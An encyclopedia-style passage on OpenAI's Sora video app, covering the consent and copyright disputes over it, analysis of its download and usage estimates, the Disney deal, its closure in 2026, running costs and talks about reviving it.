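The talent agency WME told OpenAI that all WME clients were opting out of the use of their likenesses and their work. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said OpenAI was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases", according to Stanford Law School's *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025).

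OpenAI first responded by offering to block characters at their owners' request and to act on complaints. On 3 October it went further, promising rights holders "more granular control" over how people used their characters, but it did not say whether it would remove existing videos. Three days later, the head of the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, still criticised OpenAI. Later in October, a Japanese trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli demanded that OpenAI stop using their works.

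Siegler had warned that if OpenAI locked down every "fun" idea, "the train will stop quickly", and complained that it was annoying to wait for a video only to have it fail. OpenAI could avoid blocking such ideas by reaching licensing deals with the rights holders, as it did with Disney in December.

### Likenesses of the living and the dead

OpenAI required consent to depict living people. The system card states that Sora blocked videos of real people unless they had recorded a cameo. But someone who consents to appear in a friend's video may not agree to everything the friend thinks of. One widely shared clip used Altman's cameo to show him stealing a graphics processor from a shop, in the style of security footage. Rachel Tobac, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Isaac and Tan that Sora made it "really easy to create a believable deepfake".

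OpenAI responded by letting people write instructions that limited how others could use their cameo. It later added an option to restrict major changes to a person's appearance and embarrassing situations. But by March 2026, users could upload and animate photos of family and friends after declaring that everyone shown had agreed. The people in the photos no longer had to record anything, so OpenAI was relying on the uploader's word, backed by stricter content filters.

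Dead people could not record a cameo, but users could still make videos of some of them because Sora's block on public figures evidently did not cover them all. Siegler was amused by a video of John F. Kennedy confessing his love of the *Care Bears* films. Pixel Envy described a feed full of videos of Martin Luther King Jr., whose "I Have a Dream" speech users had rewritten to complain about OpenAI's restrictions. Relatives of Robin Williams and other late celebrities asked OpenAI to act.

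In October OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let the estates of other deceased figures opt out. Sora required advance consent only for living people.

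## Downloads, the Android release and the closure

Despite the early disputes, Sora was No. 3 on the US App Store within two days of its release, as 9to5Mac reported, and on 3 October it overtook Google's Gemini to reach No. 1. On 9 October Bill Peebles wrote on X that the app had passed a million downloads in under five days. He added that this was faster than ChatGPT's iPhone app, even though Sora required invitations and was available only in North America, according to BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT*.

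### The comparison with ChatGPT

Most of the other download figures in the press came from Appfigures, a firm that models downloads from app store data. They are estimates, not counts by Apple, Google or OpenAI.

Appfigures estimated that Sora had 627,000 downloads in its first seven days, compared with 606,000 for ChatGPT's iPhone app in its first week in May 2023. But ChatGPT had launched only in the United States. Without the 45,000 downloads that Appfigures attributed to Canada, Sora had 582,000, or 96% of ChatGPT's total, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI’s Sora nearly matches ChatGPT’s launch with 627,000 iOS downloads*. Near parity was still impressive because Sora, unlike ChatGPT, required an invitation.

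These estimates contradict Peebles' post, which reported a million downloads in five days, compared with the estimated 627,000 in seven. Peebles presumably had OpenAI's own numbers. By the time of the Android release, Appfigures had raised its estimate of Sora's first-day iPhone downloads from 56,000 to about 110,000, according to Dataconomy.

Appfigures originally estimated that Sora had 56,000 downloads on its first day, well behind the first days of ChatGPT (81,000) and Gemini (80,000). Its revised estimate of 110,000 puts Sora ahead of both, unless Appfigures had undercounted them too. Appfigures now attributed 69,300 of Sora's first-day downloads to the United States, which leaves about 40,000 for Canada, nearly as many as it had originally estimated there for the whole week.

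If 63% of the million downloads Peebles reported also came from the United States, Sora had about 630,000 American downloads in five days, slightly more than the estimate for ChatGPT in seven. This calculation is rough, but it shows that little can be concluded from the 96% figure. Sora and ChatGPT had similar numbers of downloads in their first weeks, and the data aren't precise enough to show which had more.

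### The Android release

OpenAI released the Android app on 4 November 2025 in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. Appfigures estimated 470,000 downloads on the first day, more than four times its revised first-day estimate for the iPhone app.

The comparison is uneven because the iPhone app had started in only two countries and new users had needed invitations, as Digital Watch's *Appfigures revises iOS estimates as Sora’s launch on Android launch leaps ahead* pointed out. Reports differ on how far OpenAI relaxed the invitation requirement for Android. Digital Watch said OpenAI had ended invitations in the top markets. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s Sora Video App Launches on Android in Seven Countries* said OpenAI had waived them temporarily in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and that people elsewhere might still need one.

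In the United States alone, Android's first-day downloads also exceeded the iPhone's by just over four to one, at about 296,000 to 69,300, so the extra countries don't explain the gap. The waiver probably mattered more, along with the five weeks of publicity that had reached Android owners before they could install the app.

The first day of the Android release accounted for about a third of the 1.4 million Android downloads that Appfigures estimated for November. Within a week, Sora's daily downloads had fallen behind TikTok's, according to Broderick and Bumas in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*.

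### When downloads fell

Downloads peaked in November and had dropped by more than half by January. How bad December was depends on which Appfigures data one uses. Broderick and Bumas gave separate figures for iPhone and Android, while Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gave later totals for both together:

| Period | iPhone, Broderick and Bumas | Android, Broderick and Bumas | Sum of the two | Total, Neowin |
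|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September to 31 October 2025 | 2.7 million | not yet released | 2.7 million | 3.0 million |
| November 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 3.3 million | 3.2 million |
| December 2025 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 3.2 million | 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | – | – | – | 1.2 million |

The two versions give nearly the same figure for November but differ by a million downloads for December. In the earlier one, growth on Android almost made up for the decline on the iPhone. In the later one, downloads fell 32% in December and another 45% in January. Appfigures had already revised its launch figures once, so the later version is probably a correction, but neither article explains the difference.

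Neowin's first total also combines 2.5 million downloads for October with 0.5 million for September. The September figure can't be right, because the app was out for only one day that month and even the revised estimate for that day was about 110,000. Some October downloads may have been counted in September.

*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), a report from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put Sora at more than 12 million downloads by 18 December but gave no source for the number. Neowin's figures add up to only 8.4 million by the end of that month.

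Sora was still attracting a lot of new users by the standards of most apps, but its rival TikTok had over 18 million downloads in December.

Videos made with Sora also became less popular on other platforms. Accounts that reposted them on Instagram and YouTube had their biggest successes in the week or two after launch, Broderick and Bumas found, and one of the best-known Instagram accounts stopped posting after a few weeks. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag reached a million views. That count leaves out videos posted without a hashtag, so it is a sign of fading interest rather than a measure of Sora's audience.

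### Spending and use

People spent very little in the app. Appfigures estimated consumer spending at $540,000 in December, the best month, and *OpenAI's Sora app sees 45% decline in downloads* (Gülen, 2026) reported $367,000 for January. The total by then was about $1.4 million, including $1.1 million from Americans. That is about 15 cents for each of the app's nearly 10 million downloads. These figures probably leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, some of which people may have bought partly for Sora, and they don't include what developers paid for the API.

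Retention, the share of new users who still open an app a given number of days after installing it, is more telling than downloads. Moore and Moore cited an estimate from Sensor Tower, another app-tracking firm, that fewer than 8% of Sora's users remained after 30 days. They wrote that the figure is above 30% for top consumer apps. They considered Sora very successful as a creative tool but less so as a social app.

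Sensor Tower also estimated that users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok, according to a Financial Times headline reproduced in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora*. OpenAI had said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed, so it could have called 13 minutes a success. The retention figure is harder to excuse, because users who no longer open the app aren't making videos with it either.

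In October 2025 Altman told employees that 20% to 30% of users had made videos, according to Palazzolo in *How OpenAI’s Sora is Evolving Like TikTok*. The rule of thumb, which Ben Thompson had begun to doubt, is that about 1% of users create. Altman's figure supports Thompson's view that many more people will make things if doing so is easy. But it describes early users, many of whom had sought out an invitation, and it does not show how many made another video a month later.

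Daily users peaked at about 1 million and later fell below 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Kotaku. Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users was much higher, at 4.7 million in March 2026. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) compared that estimate with 7.8 million for Kling.

The daily and monthly figures are compatible if most people opened Sora only occasionally. Together, they suggest that about one in ten monthly users opened the app on a given day. Moore and Moore put the same ratio at 36% for ChatGPT.

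### The Disney agreement

In December 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with Disney that might have drawn users back to Sora. For three years starting in early 2026, they would be able to make videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney would show a selection of these videos on Disney+ and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

*Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reports that the licence did not cover the characters' voices or any real actors, and that users could not show the characters with drugs or alcohol, in sexual situations, or alongside other companies' characters. OpenAI would pay Disney to use the characters, at an undisclosed rate. Disney would become a major customer of OpenAI, giving ChatGPT to its staff and building tools with OpenAI's APIs. The deal still depended on further negotiation and the approval of the companies' boards.

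Broderick and Bumas suggested that Sora might have worked best as an advertisement to attract a partner like Disney. They expected the remaining users to misuse the characters. Some users were already making Pixar-style versions of the 11 September attacks.

Disney left the agreement when OpenAI announced Sora's closure, and gave up its planned investment. In a statement quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*, Disney said it would continue to work with AI platforms that respected intellectual property. 404 Media noted that Disney's characters had never become available in the app. Neowin had observed that Sora's downloads kept falling despite the partnership, but this is weak evidence of the characters' appeal, since users never had access to them.

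### The closure and OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026, less than six months after the launch, that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app", as AP (2026) reported. It did not initially give a closing date. The app and website closed on 26 April, and the API on 24 September. OpenAI let users export their videos before it deleted their data, and they could spend unused credits on Codex, its coding tool.

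Besides closing the app, OpenAI said it would not offer video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). On the same day, the company moved away from handling purchases in ChatGPT and towards helping people browse products. Axios saw these changes as part of a broader move from eye-catching consumer products to business customers ahead of a possible stock market listing.

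Explaining the closure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the company was narrowing its focus while demand for computing power grew (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, spoke of "hard choices" about where to use that power, according to City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*.

The Wall Street Journal's less flattering account, summarised by The Decoder, cited the shrinking audience, the copyright trouble and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos were damaging the company's brand. It said the deciding factor was competition from Anthropic, which led OpenAI to move computing power to coding, business products and AI agents. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Sora team had proposed a new model that would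 make videos within ChatGPT, but the company decided training it would cost too much.

### What Sora cost to run

Estimates of Sora's cost range from $1 million to $15 million a day. The lower figure is a loss rather than a cost, and the Wall Street Journal attributed it to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The two are nearly equal here, because even in December users were spending only about $17,000 a day in the app.

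Forbes reached the higher figure by multiplying several assumptions, set out in Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos*. A 10-second clip took about 40 minutes of graphics processor time, rented at just under $2 an hour, so each clip cost about $1.30. Sora had an estimated 4.5 million users, and a quarter of them posted an average of 10 videos a day. That comes to about 11.3 million clips a day, at a cost of nearly $15 million.

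The assumption of a quarter fits what Altman had told his staff. The weak point is the 4.5 million, which treats everyone who used the app as if they were using it every day. Replacing it with the Wall Street Journal's figures for daily users, and leaving the other assumptions alone, brings the estimate much closer to the newspaper's:

| Daily users | Clips a day | Cost a day at $1.30 a clip |
|---|---|---|
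| 4.5 million (Forbes) | 11.3 million | $14.6 million |
| 1 million (reported peak) | 2.5 million | $3.3 million |
| 500,000 (after the decline) | 1.25 million | $1.6 million |

Ten videos a day also seems high for an average creator, and a lower number would close most of the remaining gap. A loss of around $1 million a day is therefore believable for the app's last months, but $15 million a day is probably too high even for its best weeks.

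Peebles had admitted in 2025 that the economics were "completely unsustainable". Altman had said that advertising alone could not pay for the computing, though he thought a mix of advertising and high fees for heavy users might.

Still, a cost of $1 million a day is about $365 million a year, less than 3% of the $13 billion in annual revenue that Windows Central cited for OpenAI. The company could have afforded that for a product it believed in. The shortage of computing power better explains the closure, because processors making videos could not be used for the coding tools that OpenAI needed to compete with Anthropic. Press reports and OpenAI's statements largely agree on this.

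Sora's users did not rush to a competitor. In the week after the announcement, Kling's weekly users rose by about 100,000, or 4%, to 2.6 million, according to Bloomberg. The Sora app was still running then, so its users did not need to leave yet.

### Talks about a revival

In September 2026 The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles, who had left OpenAI, was starting a company with Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive. They planned to train their own video models and sell them to filmmakers, and were talking to investors.

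In October, less than three weeks after OpenAI shut down the API, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to let this company take over Sora, adapt it and sell it as professional software or services. *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarises the details. The third founder is Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the trained numbers that would let it run and modify Sora itself. AI companies usually guard weights closely, though Peebles already knew how OpenAI had built and trained the model.

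Neither company had commented publicly when the report appeared. On 16 November, the notice at the top of OpenAI's launch post still described Sora as "no longer available".
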